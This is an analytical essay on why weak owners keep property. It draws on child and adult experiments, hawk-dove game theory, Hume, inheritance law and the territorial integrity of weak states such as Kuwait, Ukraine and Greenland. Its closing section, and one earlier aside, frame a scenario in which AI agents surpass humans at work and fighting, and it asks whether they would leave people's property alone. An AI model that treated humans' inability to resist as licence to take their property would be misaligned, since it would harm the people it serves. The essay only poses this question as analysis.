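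In *Not by Strength Alone*, Pietraszewski and Shaw (2015) set ownership against strength in stories, because it would be unethical to make children fight. They showed pairs of cardboard dolls to children aged six to eight and asked who would win a fight. In a typical story, Brian accidentally drops his toy car, and he and Paul, a larger boy who likes the car, fight over it. A different group of 35 children heard each set of stories.

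| First boy against second boy | Children who expected the first boy to win |
|---|---|
| Owner against non-owner of the same size | 86% and 89% (two groups) |
| Smaller against larger, neither an owner | 9% to 14% (three groups) |
| Smaller owner against larger non-owner | 40% |
| Smaller, hungry owner against larger, full non-owner | 71% |
| Smaller but stronger boy against larger, weaker boy | 86% |

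Pietraszewski and Shaw compared the children's answers with the war of attrition, a contest won by the side that persists longer. In this model, the stronger side inflicts harm faster, but a side that values the prize more will endure more harm. A contestant half as strong as its opponent should therefore win if it values the prize more than twice as much. The children's answers followed the same logic. The children expected hunger to help a boy win a sandwich but not a toy. They didn't expect owning one thing to help him win another, or being good at maths or dancing to help a small boy win.

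The 40 per cent for a small owner is far above the 9 to 14 per cent for a small boy who owned nothing, so the children apparently thought that ownership would help him. This comparison is slightly unfair because the stories about size alone did not mention any object to fight over. The 40 per cent is also far below the nearly 90 per cent for an owner facing a boy his own size. (With 35 children, 40 per cent is statistically indistinguishable from an even split.) The children therefore did not expect ownership to protect a small boy as well as it protected an equal.

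These are predictions about strangers in a story, and children who expect a large boy to seize a small boy's toy might never do so themselves. The question was also about a fight that had already begun, when the challenger had already failed to respect the owner, so the answers don't show how often he would have walked away instead.

Pietraszewski and Shaw mention a reason to doubt that respect for ownership would extend to weak owners. An individual gains most by appealing to ownership when the other party is stronger and using force when the other party is weaker. They suggest that owners must therefore show from time to time that they will defend their property, which a helpless owner cannot do.

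### Adults with no one to enforce the rule

The law usually protects adults' possessions, so experimenters who want to study possession itself have to create a setting where taking is allowed. In *The Territorial Foundations of Human Property*, DeScioli and Wilson (2011) built a virtual world in which each participant controlled a figure that could gather food and fight others for it. Participants could exchange the food for real money. The researchers spread the food evenly over the landscape in one version and concentrated it in patches in the other.

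When food was in patches, the first to arrive at a patch was more likely to win it. When food was everywhere, damaging fights were rare and arriving first gave no advantage. DeScioli and Wilson conclude that people adopt an ownership convention in response to damaging fights. This fits the hawk-dove game, but it gives less reason to expect respect for weak owners, who cannot make a fight damaging. First arrivals may also have won partly by fighting harder, and an average over all of them does not show how the weakest did.

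Several researchers had already run the hawk-dove game in the laboratory, but *Possession is Nine-Tenths of the Law* (Fabbri, Rizzolli and Maruotti, 2020) was apparently the first study to make possession the difference between the players. Its 474 participants, mostly students at a university in Rome, played 30 rounds in groups of six and were randomly paired within the group each round. The instructions called hawk and dove A and B, and never used the words "property" or "possession".

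The prize was 50 tokens, worth one euro, and the cost of a fight was 100. A hawk that met a dove took all 50 tokens. Two hawks lost 25 tokens each. Two doves got 15 each, because sharing carried a small cost. The owner and the challenger faced the same payoffs, so they were always equally powerful.

In three versions, one player received the 50 tokens before each choice, either by chance, by finding a hidden code on the screen before the other player, or by moving more sliders into position in one minute. In the other two versions, neither player held the tokens, and the players only received the labels "red" and "blue", either by chance or according to who found the code first.

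Fabbri and colleagues plotted how often players chose hawk, then used a regression to estimate the differences. Converting those estimates back into percentages gives rough rates for a typical player.

| How the two players came to differ | Owner plays hawk | Challenger plays hawk |
|---|---|---|
| Owner earned the tokens by moving sliders | 73% | 32% |
| Owner found the code and got the tokens | 67% | 42% |
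| Owner got the tokens by chance | 57% | 36% |
| One player found the code and got a colour label | 61% | 31% |
| Both players got colour labels by chance | 54% | 52% |

In the fourth row, the "owner" is the player who found the code. In the last row, it is the player with whichever colour did better in that group's early rounds. Random colours could in theory have worked as well as possession, but nearly all the groups using them failed to agree on a rule. Possession favoured the owner in all three versions, and the reverse rule never became established. To agree on a rule, people seem to need a difference that already means something to them.

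Respect for possession was far from complete, however. Challengers attacked in roughly a third of cases or more, even though two hawks both lost money. If owners play hawk with probability h, a challenger earns 50 − 75h tokens on average by attacking and 15(1 − h) by giving way. A challenger who cared only about tokens should therefore attack when h is below 7/12, or about 58 per cent. Owners who had worked for their tokens fought back more often than that, so attacking them earned less than giving way. Owners who got their tokens by chance fought back at about the break-even rate, so attacking them earned about as much as giving way, but challengers still held back almost two times in three.

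This weakly suggests restraint beyond the fear of a fight, but the percentages are approximate and a player who dislikes risk would also hold back. A clearer test would change one payoff, so that an owner who played hawk did no damage and a challenger who attacked always got 50 tokens. Any remaining restraint could not then be due to fear of a fight. Fabbri and colleagues did not include such an owner.

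The endowment effect, people's tendency to value a thing more once they have it, may explain the owners' readiness to fight. Fabbri and colleagues cite a model by the economist Herbert Gintis in which losing a possession hurts its owner more than gaining it would please a challenger, so the owner fights harder. This helps with the earlier problem that an owner's threat to fight may not be believable. An owner with even odds of winning gains by fighting if it values the thing more than avoiding injury. But an owner with only a 15 per cent chance must value the thing nearly six times as much as avoiding injury, and an owner with no chance gains nothing by fighting, however attached it is to the thing.

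### When the other person cannot respond

The dictator game, an experiment used by economists, comes closer to the case of a helpless owner. One person decides how to divide some money, and the other has to accept the result. In some versions, the decider can take money the other person already has. The owner cannot resist, so someone who cared only about money would take as much as the rules allow.

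Fabbri and colleagues report ample evidence that deciders in these games respect property "to some extent", citing a 2019 study by Faillo and co-workers. This is direct evidence that some people leave a powerless person's holdings alone when they could take them without penalty in the game, but "to some extent" implies that people also take.

Young children are not especially generous, since they usually keep most of a windfall when asked to share it. Yet Kanngiesser and colleagues cite studies in which preschoolers respected the belongings of absent owners, who could not defend them. Children's respect also depends on how good the owner's claim is, for example whether the owner made the thing or only found it.

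People in these cases probably hold back because they feel that taking would be wrong or worry about what others would think. Either motive counts as K because neither depends on the owner's strength. Wilson (2015), in *Further Towards a Theory of the Emergence of Property*, argues that the motive is a sense of wrong. Economists often define a property right as the ability to use a thing, but Wilson objects that a thug who knocks someone down and takes his bag has that ability too. On this view, people use a shared sense of right and wrong to work out rules of property in a new situation.

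As evidence, Wilson cites laboratory economies in which participants produced goods and could talk to one another. In an early version, the software made theft impossible. Kimbrough, Smith and Wilson removed that protection in 2010, so the eight participants in each session had to work out for themselves what belonged to whom. Some groups failed, though they presumably had much the same morals as the groups that succeeded. This suggests that a sense of right and wrong is not enough on its own. Participants apparently also have to agree on how their principles apply and expect one another to follow them.

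A moral K may be too small to protect anything valuable. The adults in the hawk-dove experiment competed for one euro at a time and went home with 14 on average, and the children could gain two gummy bears. Someone who would feel bad enough about stealing to give up one euro might not give up a thousand. If the discomfort does not grow as fast as the prize, that person will take from a helpless owner once V passes some threshold. These experiments show that the threshold is above zero for many people, but they cannot show how high it is.

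Being observed probably raises K as well. An adult was present with the kindergarten children. The students in Rome made their choices at computers and collected their money privately, which reduces the fear of embarrassment, but they knew researchers would see the data.

Habits learned under law may also help explain why participants respect possession. Fabbri and colleagues ran their experiment in a laboratory because they could not otherwise separate respect for possession from fear of punishment. But students still know in a laboratory that stealing is usually a crime, and Fabbri and colleagues accept that upbringing may have inclined the students towards the owner's side. They answer that studies of young children suggest an innate tendency. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because a four-year-old has already spent years among adults who make children give things back. Children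 in several quite different societies recognise claims based on work, which counts against a purely local habit, though all of those societies may teach it. Kanngiesser and colleagues expect that children from places with very strong norms of equal sharing might divide unequal earnings differently.

The owner in these experiments is also powerless only briefly, and only because of the rules. The kindergarten child who had to wait 45 seconds got the head start in the next trial, and both players in a dictator game are ordinary adults who could meet as equals outside it. People may respect someone in that position because they can easily imagine being there. The experiments with gummy bears and tokens don't show whether people would be as restrained towards an owner who was much weaker in every encounter and always would be.

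## Owners who cannot fight but are protected by law

Suppose a six-month-old infant inherits a house. The infant cannot lock the door, call for help or understand that anyone has taken anything, so any adult neighbour could move in. The owner's chance of winning a fight, q, is zero. Yet where courts work, infants usually keep the houses they inherit, even though they stay helpless for years, far longer than the 45 seconds a kindergarten child had to wait in the gummy-bear experiment. Their protection has to come from K, the penalty that other people impose on a taker, which must exceed V.

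### What taking the house would cost

Let the house be worth £200,000 to the neighbour (the figures here are invented, to show the arithmetic). If nobody else cared, seizing it would be worth the full £200,000. Now suppose that a court finds out with probability p, makes the neighbour give the house back and imposes a penalty F. Seizing the house is then worth

(1 − p)V − pF.

K is p(V + F), because a neighbour who has to return the house loses its value, V, as well as the penalty, F. The neighbour does better to leave the house alone if F is greater than V(1 − p)/p.

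| Chance that the court finds out | Penalty needed, besides returning the house |
|---|---|
| 20% | more than £800,000 |
| 50% | more than £200,000 |
| 80% | more than £50,000 |
| 95% | more than about £10,500 |

A stolen house is hard to hide, since the neighbour has to live in it or let it in full view of the street. The last row is therefore the most realistic for a house, and a penalty of about a twentieth of the house's value is enough to deter the theft. A ring is easier to hide. If a visitor who pockets a £2,000 ring has a one in twenty chance of being found out, the penalty has to exceed £38,000, which is 19 times the ring's value.

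Owners who rely on other people to protect their property are safer when it is large and stays in place. The subordinate macaques, by contrast, kept their raisins because they could run off with them.

An infant cannot report a theft, so the thief's chance of being caught, p, depends on whether someone else is watching. A guardian may therefore be more dangerous than a neighbour. A guardian who quietly sells the infant's furniture runs little risk unless another person checks the accounts.

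### Why other people bother

The table assumes that the court will act. Judges and police officers act partly because it is their job, but that doesn't explain why everyone else keeps paying and obeying them.

One answer goes back to the Scottish philosopher David Hume, whose *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) describes property as a convention. Each person leaves other people's goods alone on the understanding that they will do the same. The economist Robert Sugden (2019), in *Hume's theory of justice and Vanderschraaf's Vulnerablity Objection*, restates the idea in terms of game theory. Everyone follows the rule, expects others to follow it, and prefers to follow it given that others do. Everyone also prefers this to having no rule. In a small society, self-interest could sustain such a rule without help from morality.

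In a large society the temptation to cheat is stronger, because one theft does little visible damage to the general practice. Hume argues that bystanders share the victim's distress through sympathy, so they come to disapprove of theft even when it does them no harm. In Sugden's version, people resent it when someone deliberately harms them by doing what they had good reason to expect nobody would do, and others who follow the rule share that resentment.

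An infant doesn't resent losing a house, so relatives and neighbours would have to resent it on the infant's behalf. It seems plausible that they would, but evicting a determined neighbour takes more effort than disapproving. Hume thought that large societies need governments to enforce the rules.

### When punishing a thief pays

Enforcement is easier to explain if the enforcers profit from it. On Yasawa Island in Fiji, villagers who persistently fail to help with communal work get a bad reputation, and then somebody, often a person with an old grudge, may steal their crops. The village would normally investigate a theft, but it ignores the theft when the victim has a bad reputation.

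Bhui, Chudek and Henrich (2019) modeled this practice in *How Exploitation Launched Human Cooperation*. In the model, people occasionally get a chance to rob someone. The thief gains t and the victim loses d. Robbing a person in good standing puts the thief in bad standing, but robbing a person in bad standing has no consequences.

Suppose that nearly everyone robs only people in bad standing, and that mistakes about who did what are rare. Someone who follows this rule almost always stays in good standing, and so gains and loses almost nothing from theft. Someone who robs everybody gains t each time but is always a permitted target, and averages t − d. The rule is therefore stable if a victim's loss, d, is greater than the robber's gain, t. Punishing a thief requires no sacrifice, because the punishers keep what they take.

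In the fuller version, a proportion ρ of occasions are chances to improve one's standing by paying a cost c towards something that benefits others by b. The rule "contribute, and rob only people in bad standing" resists people who rob everyone and never contribute if

(d − t)/(c − rb) > ρ/[(1 − ρ)G].

G is the share of the time that a person who follows the rule is in good standing, and r measures how much people tend to meet others of their own type. The condition assumes that c is greater than rb. If people meet at random and mistakes are rare, r is 0 and G is close to 1. With d = 3, t = 1 and c = 1, the rule is then stable as long as fewer than two thirds of occasions are chances to contribute. Above that share, thefts are too rare for losing one's protection to be much of a threat.

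A thief might also try to restore a good reputation by contributing. Bhui and colleagues call people who rob everyone but do contribute "Mafiosos". If no one makes mistakes, the rule keeps Mafiosos out when d/t is greater than 1/(1 − ρ), so the more often thieves can repair their reputations, the more harmful being robbed must be.

This mechanism might protect the infant's house, and it has a large advantage over the retaliation described earlier because the infant doesn't have to hit back. But it assumes that other people can rob the thief. A neighbour who has strong locks and several grown sons, or who owns nothing, has little to fear from losing the community's protection.

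An infant owner may also lack good standing. In the fuller version, Bhui and colleagues calculate that people who never contribute end up permanently in bad standing, because contributing is the only way to regain good standing. Nobody is likely to suspect an infant of theft, so its safety would depend on whether the neighbours held its failure to contribute against it. If they did, anyone could take the house with impunity. Bhui and colleagues expect the simpler version, without contributions, to protect the weak and the sick. But even there, good standing means having enough friends and allies that others care what happens to you. An infant with popular parents would qualify more easily than an orphan whom nobody knows.

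### Whether a convention is enough

In *The Evolution of Property Rights* (2008), the legal scholar James Krier compares two explanations of how people went from relying on a reputation among neighbours to holding title deeds.

Most lawyers favour the explanation that people created property by design. The economist Harold Demsetz gave the example of a people in Labrador who hunted beaver on common land. When European traders began to buy furs, hunting increased, beavers became scarce, and the hunters divided the land into family territories. Demsetz concluded that property rights develop when they become worth more than they cost to set up. Krier objects that this doesn't explain how people who could not cooperate well enough to limit their hunting managed to agree on a new system and enforce it.

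Alternatively, property may have arisen without design. People deferred to possessors for the reasons in Maynard Smith's model, and the habit spread. It could even cover things whose owner was away. On the Yorkshire coast, people who gathered driftwood marked their piles with two stones, and others left the piles alone. But rising values destroy this convention once V exceeds C, whereas in Demsetz's account they lead people to create property rights. Krier therefore thinks that property began as a convention, and that governments later preserved it under scarcity and made it more complex.

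The infant's ownership of the house depends on government. The house is valuable, and the infant may never have set foot in it. Hume thought the convention could extend to inheritance, and relatives still living in the house would be a sign that it had an owner. If they have all died, a passer-by sees an empty building, and the infant's claim rests on a will, a register and a guardian with power to act.

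The economist Geoffrey Hodgson (2015), in *Much of the 'economics of property rights' devalues property and legal rights*, would not call the earlier convention property. He distinguishes property from possession by defining it as a right that a legal authority recognises and can enforce, so it always involves the state as well as the people in dispute. Some economists define a property right as the ability to enjoy a thing, but Hodgson points out that a thief who manages to keep stolen goods would then have one. The infant heir also supports Hodgson's distinction, because the infant still owns the property after a squatter moves in and takes possession.

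This dispute is partly about words, although Hodgson denies it, and Krier too relies on governments to protect anything valuable. But if Hodgson is right, we can infer little about the infant's safety from the stability of the bourgeois strategy. Animals and people might keep deferring to possessors after a state had collapsed, and that would help the squatter.

Hodgson also doubts that people obey the law mainly because they fear punishment. The psychologist Tom Tyler surveyed several hundred people in Chicago and found that the risk and severity of punishment had relatively little effect on whether they complied. Their belief that the authorities were legitimate and the law was morally right mattered more. If so, most neighbours would leave the house alone even if they were sure of getting away with taking it, and the penalties in the table are higher than needed to deter them. But surveys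 about obeying the law are weaker evidence of what people would do for £200,000.

Respect for authority can also harm a weak owner. Hodgson cites Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which most adults gave a stranger what they believed were dangerous electric shocks because a scientist told them to. People who respect the infant's title because it is the law might also accept a law that gave the house to somebody else.

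### Who counts as an owner

In *Of Justice* (1751), Hume argued that people keep rules of property because the rules are useful. He considered what this would imply if humans lived among rational creatures too weak in body and mind to resist or to make humans feel the effects of their resentment. Humans ought to treat these creatures gently, he concluded, but would owe them no justice, and the creatures could own nothing against human wishes: "Our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions." In the terms used here, q is zero and the only K is human kindness.

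Hume thought this was plainly the situation of animals. He wrote that Europeans had been "tempted" to imagine themselves in the same position towards the native peoples of America, and had abandoned all restraints of justice. In many nations men also denied women any property, although he thought women could usually break up the men's alliance and share in their rights.

Strength alone cannot explain why a settler's infant heir kept a house while Native Americans lost land. The infant could not fight but was protected by the colony's courts, whereas Native Americans could fight and often did.

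Readers disagree about which humans, if any, Hume's passage would exclude. *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable* (Zagorac 2015) reports several answers. Martha Nussbaum thinks the passage leaves out people with physical and mental disabilities. Simon Hope replies that Hume wrote of another species, and that humans depend on one another too much for any of them to be so unequal. Brian Barry observes that humans would fit the description if they met a species with far better technology, a possibility that also bears on AI agents. Annette Baier's *Hume on Resentment* (1980) stresses that Hume's true society includes only rough equals, whose interests help shape its conventions.

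Sugden thinks it matters less than it seems whether the infant is owed justice or only kindness. Hume regarded a father's duty to care for his children as a duty of humanity, and Sugden takes it to be as strict as the duty to repay a debt. In Hume's time the law also required every British parish to support its destitute inhabitants out of local taxes. Zagorac is less reassured, because kindness favours people who are close to us, leaves open how much we should do, and in Hume's account does not require us to put a weaker party's interests before our own. The last limit matters most for the infant, since a neighbour who wants the house has an interest directly opposed to the infant's.

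Sugden also describes a rule that would include the weak. Workers in a group collect money for any member in good standing who falls sick, and a worker who refuses to pay loses that standing. Suppose the group also treats people who can never pay as always in good standing. If there are not too many of them, it is in every other worker's interest to follow the rule, because a worker who refuses to help one of them loses the right to receive help later. The same change would fix the theft model. If the community always counted the infant as in good standing, a thief would lose as much by robbing the infant as by robbing anyone else.

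It is unclear why self-interested people would adopt this amendment. In *Sharing with the vulnerable?*, Eriksson (2022) raises this problem for a similar model by the philosopher Peter Vanderschraaf, in which people punish anyone who refuses to share with the innocent. Eriksson points out that almost any behaviour can be stable with suitable punishments. Contributors would be even better off under a rule that excluded people who will never contribute, provided that they could identify them. This narrower rule would still protect most children, because they will grow up to contribute, but not an infant with a severe, permanent and obvious disability. The argument applies to restraint as well as to sharing, since nobody gains by making peace with a person who poses no threat.

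*Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage* separates the claim that rules of mutual advantage cannot protect the vulnerable from the claim that they do not guarantee protection. Models like Vanderschraaf's answer only the first claim. Sugden accepts that including people who can never contribute is not to everyone's mutual advantage. People might include them anyway because they extend a familiar rule without much thought, or because leaving them out would be inhumane, and self-interest would then keep the wider rule in place. This seems the most believable account of the infant's position, but it means that the people who enforce the rule could have set different limits on whom it protects.

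People have usually disregarded wild animals' possession of their territories and homes. A male great tit looking for a territory may stay out of a wood that another male holds, but a landowner who wants the timber can fell the tree with the nest in it. Under the rule of capture in human law, which Krier describes, a wild animal belongs to the first person to catch, trap or mortally wound it. In an 1805 New York case, the judges had to decide which of two men had taken possession of a fox, and the fox's possession of its den was not an issue.

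An infant who owns a house is less able to defend it than a fox is to defend its den, but the house is safer because the infant belongs to the group that courts and neighbours protect. Hume thought that such groups grow from the family to the society, and then to several societies, as people find it useful to deal with outsiders. Animals have little to offer in such dealings, but people sometimes protect them anyway. Where the law forbids destroying nests, a landowner who destroys one risks a fine, and the bird keeps its nest for as long as other people are willing to impose that fine.

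## Small states beside strong neighbours

Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948 and still has practically all the land it had then, although weak international enforcement would suggest that a small state's land is about as safe as a subordinate macaque's raisins in a tube tied to the floor. An infant keeps an inherited house because a court can send police to evict a squatter. A weak state whose neighbour seizes some of its land can complain to the United Nations or sue at the International Court of Justice, but neither has a police force, and Russia, China, the United States, Britain and France can each veto action by the UN Security Council.

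Many political scientists explain this by the territorial integrity norm, the rule that states should not use force to change the borders between them. *Putin is breaking 70 years of norms by invading Ukraine* treats the UN Charter's ban on "the threat or use of force against the territorial integrity" of any state as the norm's clearest expression. Zacher (2001), in *The Territorial Integrity Norm*, compared territorial wars across several periods and found that attempts to change borders by force had declined markedly over the previous half-century. Zacher concluded that states had supported the norm mainly for practical reasons, and that industrial countries chiefly feared that a territorial dispute could start another major war.

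### Fewer states disappear

In *State Death* (2007), Fazal studied two centuries of invasion and occupation, counting a state as dead when it formally lost control of its foreign policy to another state. Nearly half the states of 1816 no longer exist, but few have disappeared since 1945. In *The Return of Conquest?* (2022), Fazal writes that one state died every three years on average between 1816 and 1945, when there were about a third as many states as now. At the same rate per state, the world would now lose about one a year.

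Weak states clearly became safer after 1945, but a before-and-after comparison cannot show that the norm was responsible, because nuclear weapons arrived at the same time, two superpowers divided much of the world between them, and trade grew. In *Territorial Integrity Treaties and Armed Conflict over Territory*, Hensel, Allison and Khanani (2009) tried to isolate the norm's effect, using the treaties that states had accepted to measure its strength. General guarantees of territorial integrity were associated with less conflict over territory, while treaties that banned only violent gains were associated with more. States may sign the second kind where they already expect trouble. The norm had its strongest effects through pressure from other states that had accepted it, and weaker effects through a state's own treaties, as we would expect if it works through K, the penalty that outsiders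 impose on a taker.

Fazal's definition also shows that the norm protects borders better than it protects governments. When the Soviet Union invaded Hungary in 1956, it installed a friendlier regime and claimed no land. Fazal counts some occupations after the American invasions of Afghanistan and Iraq as violent state deaths, although the United States did not want either country's territory. A strong state that mainly wants an obedient neighbour can get most of what it wants by replacing the government, so V, the extra value of taking the land, is small. Some of the apparent respect for weak owners is therefore strong states taking control of governments instead of land.

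Even so, some rulers of weak states have trusted the norm enough to neglect their defences. Fazal cites Boaz Atzili's work on Zaire, where the dictator Mobutu Sese Seko could focus on enriching himself partly because he did not need a strong army to protect the borders.

Before 1945, a weak state's safety depended partly on whether powerful states treated it as a state. Leaders of Indian states such as Sindh and Punjab often took their treaties with Britain as recognition, but Britain never opened diplomatic missions there. Fazal reports that African and Asian countries with only commercial agreements of this kind lost their independence more often than Latin American and Middle Eastern countries where the colonial powers kept embassies and consulates.

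### Small pieces of land

A count of states that ceased to exist leaves out cases where a neighbour took only an island or a strip of border land. Altman (2020), in *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945*, compiled a more complete list of conquest attempts that includes these smaller seizures. Attempts to take whole states became rare, but attempts to take parts of states remained far more common than earlier studies had recognised. Altman's later book, *Taking Territory*, extends the list to 175 attempts between 1918 and 2024, according to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026). That is an average of about five every three years.

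The trend depends heavily on which attempts one counts. The Economist, using Altman's data but excluding small islands and uninhabited places, reports that violent attempts to take land have dropped from about one a year to nearly zero. Altman finds that seizures of the excluded places have not declined.

Before 1945, challengers often started a war and then tried to occupy a large territory. Today they more often seize a small area and then try to avoid a war, a strategy known as a fait accompli. They have increasingly picked places with few inhabitants and no garrison, where a seizure is less likely to provoke a war.

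The hawk-dove game can show why a challenger might prefer a poor target to a rich one. Let w be the chance that a seizure leads to war, and suppose that a war costs the challenger the land and a further loss L. The seizure is worth

(1 − w)V − wL.

The figures below are invented, with L set at 99 times the value of an empty islet.

| Target | V | Chance of war (w) | Value of seizing it |
|---|---|---|---|
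| Empty islet | 1 | 0.5% | 0.5 |
| Border district with a garrison | 10 | 30% | −22.7 |
| Whole country | 50 | 90% | −84.1 |

The islet is the least valuable target but the only one worth taking, because the chance of war falls faster than the value of the prize as the target gets smaller. Altman concludes that states are still willing to change borders, but are constrained from aggression likely to cause war. If that is right, the norm does little to protect the edges of a weak owner's territory. The owner could even lose a good deal of land in slices, if each were too small to be worth a war.

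Challengers also misjudge w. In his book, Altman attributes many wars since 1945 to faits accomplis that went wrong. Argentina took the Falkland Islands from a few dozen British marines in 1982, and Britain sent a fleet and retook the islands.

V is the value to whoever decides to seize the territory. *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate* (Altman and Lee, 2022) finds that the economic value of disputed land and the ethnicity of its inhabitants largely fail to explain which disputes escalate. Altman and Lee argue that people often seize territory "to be seen seizing it", and suspect that military officers' career incentives are often the cause. A worthless islet can have a high V for a colonel who wants promotion, while the country bears L.

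### Costa Rica and Kuwait

In 2010, Nicaraguan soldiers occupied about three square kilometres of uninhabited wetland that Costa Rica claimed near the mouth of the San Juan river. Costa Rica, which has armed police but no army, did not try to drive them out and went to the International Court of Justice instead. In 2011, the court ordered both countries to keep their personnel out of the area while it considered the case. It ruled in 2015 that the land belonged to Costa Rica, and Nicaragua later paid the modest compensation that the court set.

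The court could not have forced Nicaragua to comply, but the wetland was worth so little that even a small K, such as a reputation for defying the court or worse relations with the rest of the region, could exceed V. The case also resembles the experiments in which two butterflies had each held the same hilltop, because Nicaragua also claimed to own the wetland. Zacher notes that wars for territory since 1945 have mostly been over boundaries that developing countries inherited from colonial powers. In such disputes each side may believe it is the owner, and a rule of respecting owners can't settle the matter until somebody decides which side is right.

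Costa Rica has had help against larger threats. When rebels invaded from Nicaragua in January 1955, the Organization of American States sent investigators, and the United States sold Costa Rica four fighter planes for a dollar each. An attacker trying to take San José would have had to consider how the United States would respond, so the safety of the rest of the country is weak evidence of how Nicaragua would treat a neighbour without allies.

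Kuwait had far more to take. Iraq invaded in August 1990, overran the country within about two days and announced its annexation the same month. Kuwait's chance of winning alone, q, was close to zero, and the prize, V, included some of the world's largest oil reserves and escape from Iraq's debts to Kuwait. The UN imposed sanctions within days of the invasion. A US-led coalition had driven the Iraqi army out by the end of February 1991. Iraq later paid about $52 billion in compensation, finishing in 2022.

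Iraq faced the same calculation as the neighbour who seizes an infant's house. If the penalty, besides giving Kuwait back, was as large as V, invading looked worthwhile as long as Iraq thought the chance of expulsion was below one half. A week before the invasion, the American ambassador told Saddam Hussein that the United States had no opinion on Arab disputes like the one over Kuwait's border. Historians disagree about how much this mattered, but Iraq evidently did not expect to be expelled. Outside enforcement returned Kuwait's land but had not deterred the invasion.

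Other victims waited much longer. Indonesia invaded East Timor in 1975, days after a local party had declared independence from Portugal, and held it until 1999. The UN called on Indonesia to withdraw, but no coalition forced it out. East Timor had not yet won international recognition as a state, and Indonesia was a valued partner of the United States and Australia. The rule on paper was the same in both cases, but the states able to enforce it had different stakes in doing so.

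### Ukraine

Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022. Fazal, writing in the war's first weeks, contrasted the response with the one to Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990. Many countries imposed sanctions on Russia or sent weapons to Ukraine, but none joined the fighting, because Russia is much stronger than Iraq was and has nuclear weapons. Fazal thought protecting Ukraine's sovereignty was probably not worth a third world war. Other governments evidently agreed, and Russia could predict that they would. K therefore tends to be lowest for the challengers that weak owners most need protection from.

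Ukraine's resistance surprised Russia's leaders, who had apparently estimated q far too low. In the earlier hawk-dove game, a weak owner was safest when challengers could not tell that it was weak. Ukraine had the opposite problem of being stronger than it looked, and Russia was not deterred by strength it had not noticed.

Resistance after an invasion also makes the land worth less to the invader. Fazal reports that about half of the states that have died violently since 1816 later came back, and that nationalist resistance is an important predictor of which ones do. A population that fights an occupier for years can make a conquest not worth it, but this deters only invaders who foresee it.

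By the end of 2025, Russia held about a fifth of Ukraine. Fazal had warned that a limited violation that other states accept might do more lasting damage to the norm than a major one they reject. RealClearWorld's *Conquest Is Back* (2025) similarly predicts that if Russia keeps Ukrainian land, especially if other countries recognise the transfer, more powers may be tempted to try conquest. Recognition matters because a taker whose title nobody accepts may face sanctions indefinitely. A US peace plan drafted in November 2025 would have recognised Crimea and two eastern provinces as Russian in practice. Such recognition would lower K for Russia and for any later challenger that expected the same treatment.

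### Why strong states hold back

Allies are the most obvious source of K, but a weak state's location can make it hard to rely on them. Fazal found that buffer states, which lie between two rivals, are the most likely to die. Each rival worries that the other will take the state first. Suppose that a buffer state's land is worth 1 to each rival, and that losing it to the other side would harm a rival by 2. A rival that trusts the other to stay out gains 1 by invading. A rival certain that the other is about to invade gains 3, so outsiders must threaten three times the penalty to deter it. Britain occupied neutral Iceland, which had no army, in May 1940 to keep Germany from doing so.

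Trade lowers V, because a country that can buy its neighbour's oil or grain has less reason to seize the fields. This plausibly explains part of the decline in large conquests, where economic value is greatest. But it works only while the owner will sell at an acceptable price, and it could not have satisfied Iraq, which had plenty of oil and wanted money. The commercial treaties of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries did not save the states that signed them. The low value of most land does not explain the pattern by itself either, because challengers keep seizing nearly worthless land and leave rich countries alone.

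Fear of setting a precedent could restrain a state even when the victim has no allies. Kenya's ambassador to the UN, Martin Kimani, said in February 2022 that African countries had settled for the borders they inherited, though they were not satisfied with them. Inherited borders serve as a focal point, a solution that parties settle on because each expects the others to do so. If one country disputed its borders, its neighbours might dispute theirs. For a state with many doubtful borders, this risk is a real deterrent, and it does not depend on the victim's strength. It is a weaker deterrent for a great power that few others could attack, and the argument from precedent about AI agents has the same problem.

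O'Mahoney (2024), in *The Ripple Effects of the Illegitimacy of War*, doubts that a norm about territory can explain the changes, since peace treaties and declarations of war have declined along with conquests. Altman similarly sees the decline of large conquests as a symptom of war's decline. Of these explanations, the expected cost of a war, including a war with the victim's protectors, seems to fit best because it explains both the survival of rich, weak countries and the loss of empty islets.

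The states best able to punish conquest are themselves large owners. Woodrow Wilson, an early champion of territorial integrity, governed a country that had already finished expanding west across Native American land and had no clear ambition for more. After 1945, the United States saw enforcing the norm as a way to preserve a stable order in which it was the strongest state. *Territorial Integrity as an Etiquette of Thieves* (Goettlich, 2025) examines restraint from conquest in nineteenth-century imperialism. Its title suits the norm, which lets conquerors keep the land they have already taken. Self-interest makes enforcement more dependable than kindness would, as long as the enforcer doesn't want more territory.

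### Greenland

Greenland is a test case for what happens when the enforcer wants the territory it would normally protect. It is a self-governing territory of Denmark with about 57,000 inhabitants and no army, and Denmark could not defend it against the United States. In January 2025, shortly before returning to office, Donald Trump refused to rule out military or economic force to acquire it. Denmark relies mainly on NATO for protection, and the United States is NATO's strongest member, so the ally that would normally supply most of K was now the challenger.

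The value of owning Greenland to the United States (V) was smaller than the island's size suggests, because it already has a military base and wide rights to operate there under a 1951 agreement with Denmark. Ownership would add control over minerals, a permanent title, and perhaps the prestige of enlarging the country. That prestige recalls Altman and Lee's point about being seen to seize land.

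In January 2026, Denmark and several allies sent small numbers of soldiers to Greenland. Trump then threatened eight European countries with tariffs that would last until they agreed to its sale. Share prices fell, and European governments discussed retaliation. Within days, Trump said that he would not use force and withdrew the tariff threat, citing the outline of an agreement with NATO's secretary general.

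The retreat is consistent with a K made up of lost trade and damaged alliances, although the episode does not show which mattered more. A president who demands land under threat of tariffs is not respecting its owner. The soldiers could not have won a battle, so q stayed near zero. But with them there, the United States could no longer take the island without risking a fight with its own allies. Altman found that the absence of a garrison is one of the features challengers look for.

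## AI agents and human property: the argument from precedent

Greenland could not have defended itself, but Denmark's other allies could still have harmed the invader. People may one day have no stronger party to protect them. Suppose AI agents, meaning AI systems that act on their own to pursue goals over long periods, become better than people at every kind of work and at fighting. People would still own land, houses and shares, but their chance of winning a fight, q, would be close to zero. Would the agents leave people's property alone?

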